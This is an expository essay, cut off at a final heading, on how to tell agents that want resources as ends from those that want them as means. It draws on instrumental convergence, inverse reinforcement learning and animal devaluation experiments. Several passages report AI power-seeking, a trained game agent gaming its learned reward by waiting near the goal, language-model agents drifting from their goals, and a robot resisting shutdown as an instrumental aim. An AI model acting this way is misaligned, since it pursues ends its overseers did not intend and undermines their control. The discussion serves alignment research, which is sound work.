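# Telling apart agents that want resources as an end from agents that want them as a means

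## Wanting resources as a means and as an end

An agent, meaning anything that has aims and acts on them, can want resources such as money, energy, territory or computing power in two ways. It wants a resource instrumentally when it wants it for what the resource can later be used to get, and terminally when it wants it for its own sake. Many writers say "final" or "intrinsic" instead of "terminal". The difference matters to anyone trying to predict what an agent that accumulates resources will do next, but it is hard to see because the accumulation looks much the same in both cases.

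Two hypothetical agents gather energy for a thousand years. One plans to build a monument in year 1000, as large as its energy allows. The other wants the energy for its own sake. Both build collectors, use most of the energy they gain to build more, and guard their stores. An observer who arrives in year 500 can watch the agents, count what they have, and perhaps interfere a little, but has no reason to trust what they say about their plans. What could the observer learn about why each agent wants energy?

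*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats the value of an instrumental goal as derived from what the goal achieves, and the value of a terminal goal as independent of anything further. A terminal accumulator, then, is an agent that values having or gaining resources for its own sake. An instrumental accumulator values resources only for their derived value, which is how much of its final goal it can achieve by using a given stock as well as possible. Derived value depends on prices, techniques and other facts about the world. If stone becomes cheaper, for example, the monument-builder's energy is worth more to it, even though it has no more energy than before.

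Spending means irreversibly turning resources into what the agent ultimately wants. A builder spends energy when it turns it into masonry, but only invests it when it uses it to make another energy collector. The accumulation phase is the time before an agent begins to spend, and some terminal accumulators never leave it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, distrusts this division, which he describes as a two-phase picture of the future in which an agent first builds up its long-term ability to get what it wants and then uses that ability. But he grants that any agent that cares about scale should collect galaxies for a long time before turning any of them into what it values.

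### Why agents with different goals gather the same things

The instrumental convergence thesis is the best-known account of why so many agents would spend so long in the gathering phase. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Acquiring resources is one such aim, because good enough technology can convert matter and free energy into almost anything. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant resources to build defences, or computers that work out how best to run the planet. Even an agent whose whole aim is to make 32 paperclips could use further resources to check its count again and again, as long as checking didn't sacrifice anything it cares about. Bostrom allows that expansion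 may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to acquire more, or that arrives after its rivals have taken everything within reach.

An agent will not necessarily pursue something that would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that a thing is useful to an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it, which Bostrom's wording conflates. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Similarly, if the observer in year 500 sees an agent pass up a chance to gain energy, the agent may still want energy very much, whether as a means or as an end, but want something else more.

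Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes the thesis using decision theory and finds some truth in it. Tarsney imagines an agent with randomly drawn goals and measures its power by the range of probabilities it can give to the possible outcomes. If more money, energy or computing power widens that range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose more. But most real choices widen the range in some directions and narrow it in others, and the prediction doesn't apply to them.

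One of Tarsney's cases, with four possible outcomes, shows why. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to one half and leaves each of the others at one sixth. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should take A, because it can rule out the bad outcome, which would still have a one-in-six chance under B. An agent that cares about only one outcome should take B, which gives that outcome a probability of one half instead of one third. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals cannot say which option it is more likely to choose. Tarsney concludes that convergence may predict little about agents whose goals are unknown, except when they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

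So the fact that an agent gathers resources is weak evidence about why it wants them. Nearly any large goal would lead to some gathering, and the general thesis leaves open the details that might reveal the goal.

### What a terminal accumulator might want

Three ideas from decision theory help describe the possible motives. Utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. Under uncertainty, the standard model has the agent maximise expected utility, the average utility over outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Discounting means giving less weight to what comes later. At 1% a year, a gain 500 years off counts for less than a hundredth of the same gain today. An agent that discounts may still gather resources because, as Bostrom points out, discounting reduces the weight of what a future expedition would use up as well as what it would bring back. Risk aversion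 means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, and it arises when each extra unit adds less utility than the one before.

An agent can want to have resources in several different ways, and these lead to different behavior. For example, an agent that values only the stock it holds in year 1000 will run its store down to almost nothing in year 400 if it can spend the energy on collectors that will return more than they used by year 1000. Of all the agents that want resources as an end, this one is most like the monument-builder, which also cares how much there is on one particular day.

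An agent that values its stock of resources at every moment adds up its holdings over time. Suppose one plan gives it 60 units for a thousand years, and another gives it 10 units for 900 years and then 300 for the last hundred. This agent prefers the first plan, which totals 60,000 unit-years against 39,000 for the second, while an agent that values only its stock in year 1000 prefers the second. The agent that values every moment will also be slower to invest, at least if energy tied up in half-built collectors does not count as part of its stock.

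An agent may value the speed at which it gains resources. If it values the sum of its yearly gains, with losses counted as negative, it has the same preferences as an agent that values its stock at the final date, because that sum is the final stock minus the starting stock. Their preferences can differ if the first agent discounts late gains, cares about keeping up a certain pace, or counts gains and ignores losses. An agent that ignored losses would benefit from discarding its stock and gathering it again, which an agent that wanted the stock would not do.

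Agents that want resources as an end also differ in whose resources they value. An agent that values energy no matter who holds it would give its whole store to a neighbour who could make it grow faster, while one that values only its own holdings would want more back than it gave. This difference combines with all the others, so an agent might value its own stock on a particular date, or everyone's stock at every moment. A test that separates the monument-builder from one of these agents can easily fail on another.

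Real agents often want resources both as a means and as an end. Bostrom notes that people accumulate wealth partly for comfort, partly for status and influence, and occasionally for altruistic projects. A simple model gives such an agent a utility of (1 − w) times its progress on the final goal plus w times its stock of resources, with w between 0 and 1.

Even an agent with a small w may behave very differently from a pure instrumental accumulator, as an example in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) suggests. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* distinguishes a state's reward, which is what the state is worth in itself, from its value, which is what an agent acting well can expect to follow from it. The paper studies an agent whose goals blend the two. In the example, a common state has a reward of 0 and is slow to leave. It leads to an instrumental state with a reward of −1 per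 step, which leads to a terminal state with a large reward M. The agent then returns to the common state. The best course is to keep cycling through the three states. Suppose, however, that the agent's goals mistakenly assign a reward of M/20 to the instrumental state, and that a typical wait in the common state lasts 100 steps. By the agent's own reckoning, a full cycle yields about M/97 per step, while staying in the instrumental state yields M/20 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, with a true reward of −1 per step.

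Marklund and colleagues proved that in this example any fixed degree of blending has the same effect once M is large enough and the wait is long enough. The example is one small, made-up environment, and they leave a general theorem to later work. They expect the same problem wherever the end is rich but hard to return to and the means is easy to stay with. An agent whose energy store takes centuries to rebuild after it is spent is in roughly that situation, so a slight preference for holding energy might be enough to stop it from ever building a monument.

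### How a means becomes an end

An agent can come to want a resource as an end after first wanting it as a means. John Stuart Mill gave the classic description of this change in *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", because its only worth is in what it will buy. But people associate money so strongly with the things it buys that many come to desire it for itself. Their desire to possess it becomes stronger than their desire to use it, and keeps growing even as the desires that money could satisfy fade. Mill thought that people come to desire power and fame for themselves in the same way, though these also give some immediate pleasure, which money does not.

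Philosophers have objected less to this observation than to how Mill used it. Mill held that happiness is the only thing anyone desires as an end, and he accounted for the miser by counting money as part of the miser's happiness. G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, called Mill's admissions about money and virtue a "naked and glaring contradiction" of the claim that people desire only pleasure. The University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values* sets out the usual view in ethics, that money has no value once it stops being a means to something else. That view is about what is worth wanting. A miser may want money for its own sake even if it is wrong to, and predicting the miser's behaviour depends only on what the miser wants.

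*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls the process intrinsification. Having more money usually lets people get more of what they want, so they often develop a goal of acquiring it even when they have nothing particular to buy. Under the proposed mechanism, which is close to Mill's association, getting what one wanted produces a reward signal in the brain, and one comes to want whatever regularly came before it. The overview considers it feasible that AI agents could change in this way too. However, having nothing particular to buy is poor evidence of intrinsification, because a prudent agent that wants money only as a means also saves for needs it cannot yet identify, much as people buy insurance.

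In a small artificial example, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to want the keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad, who retells the case, thinks it tells us little about more capable systems, since any current language model can explain why hoarding keys and leaving the chests shut would be a mistake. But being able to explain a mistake may not be enough to avoid it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports tests in which language-model agents went through a phase of instrumental work and then had to act on the goal in their standing instructions. Most of the models drifted from that goal both during the instrumental phase and after it, and some did so while apparently aware of the right goal.

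Those models may or may not have come to value the instrumental work. Mill also noticed that people keep doing out of habit what they no longer desire, and an agent that keeps gathering resources after doing so stops serving its purpose may be acting only from habit.

### Whether the distinction is sharp

Ngo doubts that anyone can clearly sort motivations into means and ends. In *Value systematization*, he defines values as concepts that an agent finds desirable in themselves, and strategies as ways of achieving goals. He says an agent will typically drop a strategy once it stops being useful. In one of his examples, an AI system that has learned to value acquiring resources gets further training in places where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn just as much reward there, and if it is also simpler, the broader value could disappear.

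Ngo has also compared values with genes. The genes for chlorophyll are so deeply built into plants that later genes had to evolve to fit them. This makes them very hard to replace, but it doesn't make them what evolution was "for". A strategy that starts out serving some goal might become hard to replace in the same way. The agent develops further strategies to serve it, until it cannot easily give the first one up, although it never decided that the strategy mattered in itself. If that is how agents develop, a thousand years of gathering resources would change the agent, and the monument-builder might have lost its interest in monuments long before year 1000.

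This seems right as a warning about how motives change, but many means never harden into ends. Many people work for decades at jobs they never come to love, and would quit tomorrow if the wages stopped. A workable definition can rest on whether an agent's desire for a resource depends on how useful it believes the resource is, without a theory of what motives fundamentally are. Suppose we convince an agent that energy can no longer help it achieve any part of its final goal. If it stops trying to get energy, it wanted energy as a means, and if it tries exactly as hard as before, it wanted energy as an end, even if it first sought energy as a means. If it tries less hard but doesn't stop, the remaining effort roughly indicates how much it wanted energy as an end.

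Marklund and colleagues give an everyday example of the same problem. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, and her AI assistant has to work out whether she likes vegetables or is looking after her health. Her choice fits both explanations, but offering her a healthier ice cream might show which is right.

The test is hard to run in practice. The agent has to believe the news, any habit has to have time to wear off, and "useless" has to cover uses the agent has not yet thought of as well as those it has planned. Still, the test turns the puzzle of year 500 into two questions that can be investigated. The first is whether, before any spending starts, there are situations in which the best act for a terminal accumulator differs from the best act for an instrumental one. In some environments the two are identical. The second is whether, if such situations exist, competition between agents can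 favour one motive over the other. Natural selection, markets and the training of AI systems all work on what agents do, so they cannot favour either motive unless the difference affects behaviour.

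## When the two kinds of agent act identically

A distinguishing situation is one in which the best action for a terminal accumulator differs from the best action for an instrumental one. The whole accumulation phase could pass without such a situation. The argument for this is simple and valid, but few real agents meet all its premises, and each premise that fails suggests a way to tell the two kinds of agent apart.

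### The equivalence argument

The argument compares the monument-builder with an agent that wants energy for its own sake. Let w be the stock of energy an agent holds, and let c be the usefulness conditions, the prices and techniques that determine what the agent can obtain with that energy. V(w, c) is the derived value of the stock, which here is the amount of building it makes possible. The argument has five premises.

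1. The builder knows the date T on which it will start to spend, and it spends nothing earlier.
2. Nothing the builder does before T affects its monuments, except by changing the stock it will hold on that date.
3. The usefulness conditions stay as they are now, at c0, and the builder knows they will.
4. The builder plans perfectly, so it always follows the plan with the highest expected value.
5. The terminal accumulator plans just as well, has the same options and beliefs, and gives a stock w held on date T the utility U(w) = V(w, c0).

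Any plan leads to a range of possible stocks on date T, each with some probability. The builder scores a plan by averaging V(w, c0) over that range, weighted by probability. The terminal accumulator averages U(w) in the same way, and since U(w) equals V(w, c0), the two agents' scores match for each plan. They therefore build the same collectors, run the same risks and spend the same amount on guards until date T, when only the builder starts cutting stone.

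Suppose, for example, that the builder plans many monuments and uses the nearest stone first, so the first monument takes 1 unit of energy, the second 3 and the third 5. The first n monuments then take n² units in total, so w units are enough for √w monuments, if a part-built monument counts as a fraction. The terminal accumulator's utility is also √w. Each agent starts with nothing and must choose between a sure 64 units and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 225.

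Consider a builder, which wants energy only to build monuments, and a terminal accumulator, which wants energy for its own sake. Each must choose between a sure 64 units of energy and an even chance of 225 units or nothing. The gamble yields more energy on average, 112.5 units, but both agents take the sure 64. The builder can build 8 monuments with 64 units and 15 with 225, so the gamble would give it an average of 7.5. The terminal accumulator's utility is 8 for the sure amount, and its expected utility is 7.5 for the gamble. The builder avoids the gamble because later monuments take more energy to build, and the terminal accumulator avoids it because each further unit of energy adds less to its utility.

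Now suppose a new technique lets the builder make each monument with 1 unit. The 64 units would be enough for 64 monuments and the gamble would be enough for 112.5 on average, so the builder gambles. The terminal accumulator doesn't care about monuments, so it still takes the 64 units.

### Which changes separate the agents

Other changes in cost have different effects. In the table, the terminal accumulator always takes the sure 64, because its utility stays at √w.

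| Total cost of n monuments | Monuments from a sure 64 | Average monuments from the gamble | Builder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² (the original costs) | 8 | 7.5 | sure 64 |
| n | 64 | 112.5 | gamble |
| 2n² | 5.66 | 5.30 | sure 64 |
| n² plus a single fee of 36 | 5.29 | 6.87 | gamble |
| n to the power 1.9 | 8.93 | 8.65 | sure 64 |

If all costs double, the number of monuments that each stock buys falls by the same proportion, so the builder is worse off but has no reason to choose differently. In general, multiplying V by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change any choice between gambles. Only a change that alters V in some other way can affect those choices. The single fee of 36 does this, even though each monument costs the same as before, because it takes a bigger share of a small stock than of a large one.

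Changing the shape of the cost curve may not be enough to tell the agents apart either. When the total cost is n to the power 1.9, the builder becomes slightly more willing to take risks, but it still declines the gamble at a prize of 225 units. If the prize were 250 units, the builder would gamble and the terminal accumulator still would not. An observer needs both a change that affects how the builder weighs its options and a choice that was close before the change.

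All of these cases also involve risk. If every option had a certain result, both agents would choose the largest stock of energy. Changing the price of stone would then not tell them apart as long as more energy still meant more monuments, which is a reason to try making energy useless for building them.

The fifth premise may seem contrived, since an agent that wants energy for its own sake could have any utility curve for it. If an observer who knows the price of stone finds that an agent's caution fits √w exactly, that is evidence that the agent wants energy as a means to build, because the fit would otherwise be a coincidence. The evidence is weaker if the agent once wanted energy as a means. Mill's miser learned to want money while he was using it to buy things, and the strength of his desire might still depend on what money used to buy. Similarly, an agent that developed its taste for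 energy while using it to buy monuments at the old costs could have the utility V(w, c0) without any coincidence.

### Where the premises fail

Agents know that real prices and techniques change, but uncertainty about them does not by itself separate the two kinds of agent. Suppose the cheap technique has an even chance of arriving before date T, independent of the gamble's outcome. The builder then values a stock of w at the average of √w and w. It scores the sure 64 at 36 and the gamble at 60, so it gambles. A terminal accumulator with that same average as its utility would gamble too. An observer would have to wait to see whether the technique arrives. If it does not, the builder becomes cautious again, while the terminal accumulator would still take the gamble.

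Bets on whether the technique will arrive can separate the agents sooner. One ticket yields 225 units of energy only if the technique arrives, and another yields 225 only if it doesn't. A terminal accumulator is indifferent, since each ticket gives it an even chance of the same amount. The builder much prefers the first because it provides energy when energy buys more, bringing an average of 112.5 monuments, compared with 7.5 for the second. A situation can therefore distinguish the agents before the usefulness of energy changes, as long as it might change and the agent can choose whether to have more energy if that happens. Unlike the terminal accumulator, the builder would also give up a little energy to learn about the technique before deciding on a gamble.

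The start date may be uncertain as well. If the builder thinks it is equally likely to start in year 900 or year 1000, a terminal accumulator that gives equal weight to its stock in those two years will act the same way. Suppose that in year 500 the builder learns that the date is 900. A new collector takes 10 units of energy and will have returned 9 by year 900 and 12 by year 1000. If both agents value energy in proportion to its amount, the builder now refuses the collector, because it would return only 9 units by the start date. The terminal accumulator still buys it, because it returns 10.5 on average across the two years. Like news about prices, news about the date matters only to an agent that plans to spend its energy.

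The premise that nothing but the stock matters before date T is hard to satisfy. A builder with centuries to wait might practise masonry, buy rights to a quarry, or put up a small monument to see whether it stands, all of which use energy and bring none back. It might also refuse to dig for fuel under the hill where the monument will go, however much is there. The equivalence argument has to exclude every such act. It fits best where an agent's preparations are completely general, which is closer to true of money in a bank than of energy on a building site.

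Agents don't plan perfectly either. The builder has to work out what energy is worth from the price of stone, and it may get this wrong. If it later corrects the error, its choices will change even though nothing outside it has. The terminal accumulator has no such calculation to correct. But imperfect planning can also hide the difference between the two. A builder that once adopted a rule of refusing gambles, and hasn't checked it since, will keep refusing them after the new technique arrives, so it will look like a terminal accumulator until it recalculates.

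### Many motives fit the same behaviour

A general form of this problem arises in machine learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward for each step it takes and learns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each state of its environment. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward from the policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the main obstacle as degeneracy, meaning that for any observed policy, a large set of rewards would make it the best one.

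By their theorem, a reward belongs to that set if, in every state, taking a different act once and then returning to the policy would not bring more reward. A reward of zero everywhere always belongs, since an agent that cares about nothing has no reason to act otherwise. So does a reward for following the policy. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward equal to the logarithm of how often an agent chooses each act reproduces the agent's behaviour perfectly.

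Even a perfect record of an agent's behaviour in one environment leaves open how much it wants a state as an end, for the state itself, and how much as a means, for what follows it. Suppose an agent has 10 states and 4 possible acts in each, and picks better acts more often without ever ruling out the worse ones. Its reward consists of 40 numbers, one for each act in each state, but its policy supplies only 30, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the 10 missing numbers are the values of the states, meaning what the agent expects to gain from each state onward. An observer can choose any values for the states and still find a reward that fits the behaviour.

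#### Rewards that no experiment can detect

Some differences in reward never affect behaviour, even when the environment changes. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 for a change now called potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines potential shaping as adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ assigns a number to each state, with zero for terminal states, and γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later.

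This doesn't change which plan is best, because the bonuses and penalties add up to the same total under every plan. Suppose there is no discounting and Φ is the agent's stock of energy. The agent gets a bonus of 1 for each unit it gains and a penalty of 1 for each unit it loses, spends or still has at the end. If it starts with 10 units, builds up to 500 and spends them all, the bonuses come to 490 and the penalties to 500. If it builds up to 5,000 instead, they come to 4,990 and 5,000. The total is −10 in both cases.

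This agent finds gaining energy rewarding in itself, yet in any environment it gathers and spends energy exactly as the builder would, and it stops gathering when energy has no further use. No experiment can detect the extra reward, and predictions that ignore it will still be correct. This match in behavior depends on the penalties. Without the penalty for energy left at the end, the agent would be a terminal accumulator that cares about its final stock.

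Rawat and Rust describe a version that works only while the environment stays the same. The bonus is attached to the act itself and equals the average gain from that act under present conditions. For example, an agent might like building collectors in proportion to the energy they usually bring in. It acts the same as the monument-builder until the collectors start to yield less, and then it builds too many.

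In a single environment, many more differences in reward can go unnoticed. Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which ones. The best policy stays the same if each state is assigned any value and rewards are chosen so that the acts that were best before exactly achieve those values and all other acts fall short. They also proved that evidence from one environment may not constrain rewards in another. If rewards can depend on the state an act leads to, and the evidence fixes only the average reward of each act where the agent was observed, then the inferred reward could be anything for every act whose consequences are different in the new environment. Someone who has only seen the agent where energy can be turned into monuments therefore has no guarantee about what it will want where energy can't be used that way.

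#### What experiments can recover

Deliberately changing the environment does help. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the uncertainty that experiments can remove from the uncertainty that they can't. The second kind is mostly about the scale and zero point of the rewards. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, for the same reason that doubling the building costs didn't change the builder's gambles. An experimenter who can set up any environment can settle the rest in a small number of trials, except for the possibility that the agent cares about nothing.

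This result is more encouraging than the one on potential shaping, because Amin and Singh consider only rewards for being in a state, which excludes a reward for gains with a matching penalty for losses. If an observer assumes that a terminal accumulator values holding energy, experiments can in principle expose it.

Cao and colleagues showed that watching agents with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or in one environment with two different discount rates, can be enough to identify that reward. A more patient agent gives more weight to what follows an act, so comparing it with a less patient one separates the immediate reward from the later ones. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the conditions under which two discount rates are enough. The observer in year 500 would need a second monument-builder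 known to want the same thing and to be more or less patient than the first, and is unlikely to have one.

Economists often fill the gap by assuming the reward for one act in each state, for example by setting it to zero, and calculating the other rewards from it. Rawat and Rust call this far from innocuous, since a wrong assumption can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions once conditions change. Here, setting the reward for holding energy to zero would mean assuming from the start that the agent wants energy as a means.

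Observers can also mistake a belief for a preference. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model leaves out relevant facts, the inferred reward may include the effects of the agent's beliefs and constraints. If the builder had heard about the new technique and the observer had not, the builder's sudden boldness would look like a stronger desire for energy.

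The two kinds of agent can act identically even while they are still learning, as Wiewiora proved for potential shaping in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. One learner receives the extra rewards, while the other receives none but starts with suitably higher or lower estimates of what each act will bring. The two revise their estimates by the same amounts throughout, and under a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. An agent that seems to want energy as an end may only have started with optimistic estimates of what energy leads to.

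### When a learner mistakes a means for an end

An AI system trained on human choices is in the same position as the observer, but it also acts on its conclusions. Marklund and colleagues showed how a standard method of learning from such choices can lead the system to pursue as an end something that people want only as a means.

Their measure of performance is the average reward per step over a very long run. A state's value, V*, counts the rewards from that state onwards under the best policy, over and above that policy's average. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the one the system has learned. The learned reward conflates reward and value if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

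c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

where β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. At β = 1 the system treats value as if it were reward. The numbers c and k only allow for different units.

Their example is the cycle of common, instrumental and terminal states described earlier. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. If ε = 0.01, the wait averages 100 steps. With that ε and a reward of 1,000 in the terminal state, their formulas give these figures, with value measured from the common state.

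| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 979 | 18.6 |
| Terminal | 1,000 | 990 | 999.8 |

The instrumental state is unpleasant in itself but has nearly as much value as the terminal state, which is only one step away now that the long wait is over. With only 2% of value mixed in, the learned reward in the instrumental state rises from −1 to 18.6. The full cycle earns about 10 per step in learned reward, so the agent stays where it is. Its true reward is then −1 per step, when it could have had 9.8. With these numbers, any degree of conflation above about 1.1% has this result.

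The proof of the general theorem shows that a wait of more than 3/β steps and a prize above 9/β² are together always sufficient. For 10% conflation, that means a wait of more than 30 steps and a prize above 900.

Until it reaches the instrumental state, the conflated agent behaves the same as one with the right reward. Both try to leave the common state at every step. They act differently only when the next move would use up the position they have gained. The equivalence argument does not apply then, because no external deadline forces the agent to spend its position, and the conflated agent values that position at every step rather than on one particular date.

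The damage comes from rewarding the level of value, which gives a conflated agent its bonus again at every step it stays put. Potential shaping rewards changes in value, and would be harmless in this example. The agent would receive 979 on reaching the instrumental state, 11 more on reaching the terminal state, and a penalty of 990 on returning to the common state. These add up to zero over the cycle, and staying put earns nothing extra.

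#### How the mistake arises

A common training method asks people to compare short clips of behaviour, then infers a reward that explains their choices. It assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip and tend to prefer the higher total. Marklund and colleagues assume instead that people also count the value of the state in which a clip ends. Suppose two clips start in the common state. The first ends in the instrumental state, and the second ends where it began. A person who wants the prize prefers the first clip because it ends close to the prize. The system's model ignores what happens after the clip, so it can explain the choice only by giving the instrumental state a high reward of its own.

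Marklund and colleagues proved that the learned reward equals the value plus a constant if data is unlimited, clips are one step long, the clips in each pair start from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together. The degree of conflation is then 1, and in the three-state example the agent stays at the means even if the prize is small. With a wait of 100 steps, a prize just above 1.01 is enough to keep it there. With longer clips, the system learns some mixture of reward and value, which can still keep the agent at the means.

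The proof depends on people judging clips this way, which Marklund and colleagues offer as a plausible model of choice. They find a similar pattern in an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key and complete the level, which ends the game. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It received reward for being close to the goal and could keep collecting it indefinitely, while reaching the goal would have ended the rewards.

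Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on the choices of professionals. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer, until the patient no longer needs help. A system that has learned to value the short exercises might repeat them forever, because a cured patient would stop doing them. A provider would notice and correct this, but the system might then learn to value another intermediate step. Marklund and colleagues caution that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. They still expect the anticipation of later rewards to strongly influence what such systems learn.

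## Removing the use of a resource

The most direct way to separate the two motives is the devaluation test, in which an observer makes a resource useless for the agent's final goal and watches whether the agent still pursues it. The equivalence argument holds only if the usefulness conditions stay at c0. In the test, the observer changes them to some c1 at which V(w, c1) is the same for every stock w the agent could reach. Extra energy then adds nothing to the monument, so the builder gains nothing from another collector, while the terminal accumulator wants one as much as before.

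If gathering energy no longer benefits the builder but uses up nothing it wants, the builder is indifferent and might carry on. The test therefore requires that gathering use up something the agent still wants. Energy itself doesn't qualify, because it is now worthless to the builder, but time might. If the builder can still carve stone slowly by hand, spending time on collectors reduces how much it can carve.

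### Three versions of the test

An observer could change the world, for example by closing every quarry and letting the builder find out. An easier option is to change only the builder's belief, by falsely persuading it that the quarries have closed. The observer could also give the builder its final goal, by guaranteeing it a monument as large as any it could have built, whatever it does with its energy.

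All three work by changing what the builder believes, since it won't react to a closure it never hears about. A real closure has the advantage that the builder can check it. False news is easy to take back, but a builder that visits a quarry will discover the lie. The free monument avoids any argument about whether quarries might reopen, but the builder could still use energy, for example to guard the monument or, like Bostrom's paperclip-maker, to check on it again and again. A pure builder would also have nothing else to want, so it gives up nothing by gathering and may carry on out of indifference.

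The version of the test in which the agent gets the outcome anyway is close to a formal definition of acting for the sake of an outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that an agent intended an outcome if some other act would have been just as good for the agent, had that act been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, since she wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

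This definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist being switched off, because it would skip any of these steps that was going to happen anyway. So asking whether an agent intends to gain energy doesn't distinguish the builder from the terminal accumulator. Neither would have a reason to gather energy if the energy were guaranteed, but only the builder would lose its reason if the monument were guaranteed. The test therefore has to interfere with the resource's use while leaving the resource itself unchanged.

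An agent can also have several reasons for one act. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. An accumulator may also have mixed motives. Suppose it values each unit of energy at 8 for building and 2 for its own sake, and the effort of gathering a unit counts as 3 against that. It gathers while energy is useful for building, because 10 is more than 3, and stops when energy becomes useless for building, because 2 is less than 3. It looks as if it wanted energy only for building, but it would have carried on if the effort had counted as 1. Stopping shows only that the value the agent places on the resource for its own sake is too low to justify the effort of gathering it, so the test is most sensitive when gathering takes little effort.

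Ward and colleagues show that an observer can infer an agent's intentions from its behaviour if the agent is robustly optimal, which roughly means that it finds the best act again whenever conditions change. Many animals don't do this, and for over forty years psychologists have studied how they fall short.

### Rats and spoiled food

The devaluation test comes from research on animal learning, where researchers used it to find out whether a rat presses a lever to get the food it brings. Pressing corresponds to gathering energy, and the food to the monument. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used sugar pellets and grain pellets. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind and gave them the other without requiring a press. According to Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in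 Rats*, each rat earned 50 rewards at one per press, then 50 more at an average of one for every nine presses.

The experimenters then removed the lever and taught the rats to dislike one of the foods by making them ill after they ate it. For the experimental group this was the food they had worked for, and for the control group it was the free food. When the experimenters returned the lever, pressing it no longer produced food, and the experimental group pressed it less than the controls did. Adams and Dickinson found this in two experiments, one that gave the two foods on separate days and one that alternated them within each session. A later test confirmed that both groups had come to dislike the food paired with illness about equally, so illness alone could not explain the difference.

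The test has to withhold the food. If each press delivered a nauseating pellet, a rat might stop because pressing had become unpleasant, even if it had never pressed to get food. With no pellets, any difference between the groups must come from what they learned in training, as Perez and Dickinson (2019) explain in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. Likewise, an observer of the monument-builder should look at how it reacts to the news about the quarries, before it has had any bad experience with a new collector.

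The rats pressed less, but they didn't stop. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* quotes Dickinson's later view that the remaining presses were habitual and did not depend on what the food was currently worth. On this account, a single act can have two causes: the rat's knowledge that pressing brings food and a habit of pressing whenever it sees the lever.

#### How training produces habits

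In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards with rats that had earned 500, at one reward per press. After 100 rewards, rats that had learned to dislike the food pressed less than controls, as before. After 500, they pressed about as much as controls. Nelson notes that the heavily trained rats did cut back once pressing produced the food again, so they had learned to dislike it but had not used that knowledge when deciding whether to press.

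Rats can also become insensitive to devaluation without as much repetition. In another of Adams's experiments, this happened to some rats that earned only 100 rewards but also received free food over nine sessions with no lever present. How food is scheduled matters too. Early attempts at the test all failed, and Perez and Dickinson point out that those experiments made food available only after some time had passed since the last reward. Rats are more sensitive to devaluation when every press has the same chance of producing food. The proposed explanation is that when rats have to wait for food to become available, pressing faster brings hardly any more of it, so they get little evidence that food depends on what they do.

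Long training does not always have this effect. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats on several actions and rewards, and found that even heavily practised actions remained sensitive to devaluation. The effect has been hard to produce in humans, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts. One possible reason is that participants learned of the devaluation through instructions about abstract rewards, which may have made them think about their goals.

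Habit is the main confound in the devaluation test. An agent that keeps gathering energy after energy becomes useless may value it for its own sake, or may only have formed a habit. Long practice, such as five hundred years of building collectors, can make a habit more likely, and so can a source that refills at its own pace, as sunlight does.

#### Telling habit from desire

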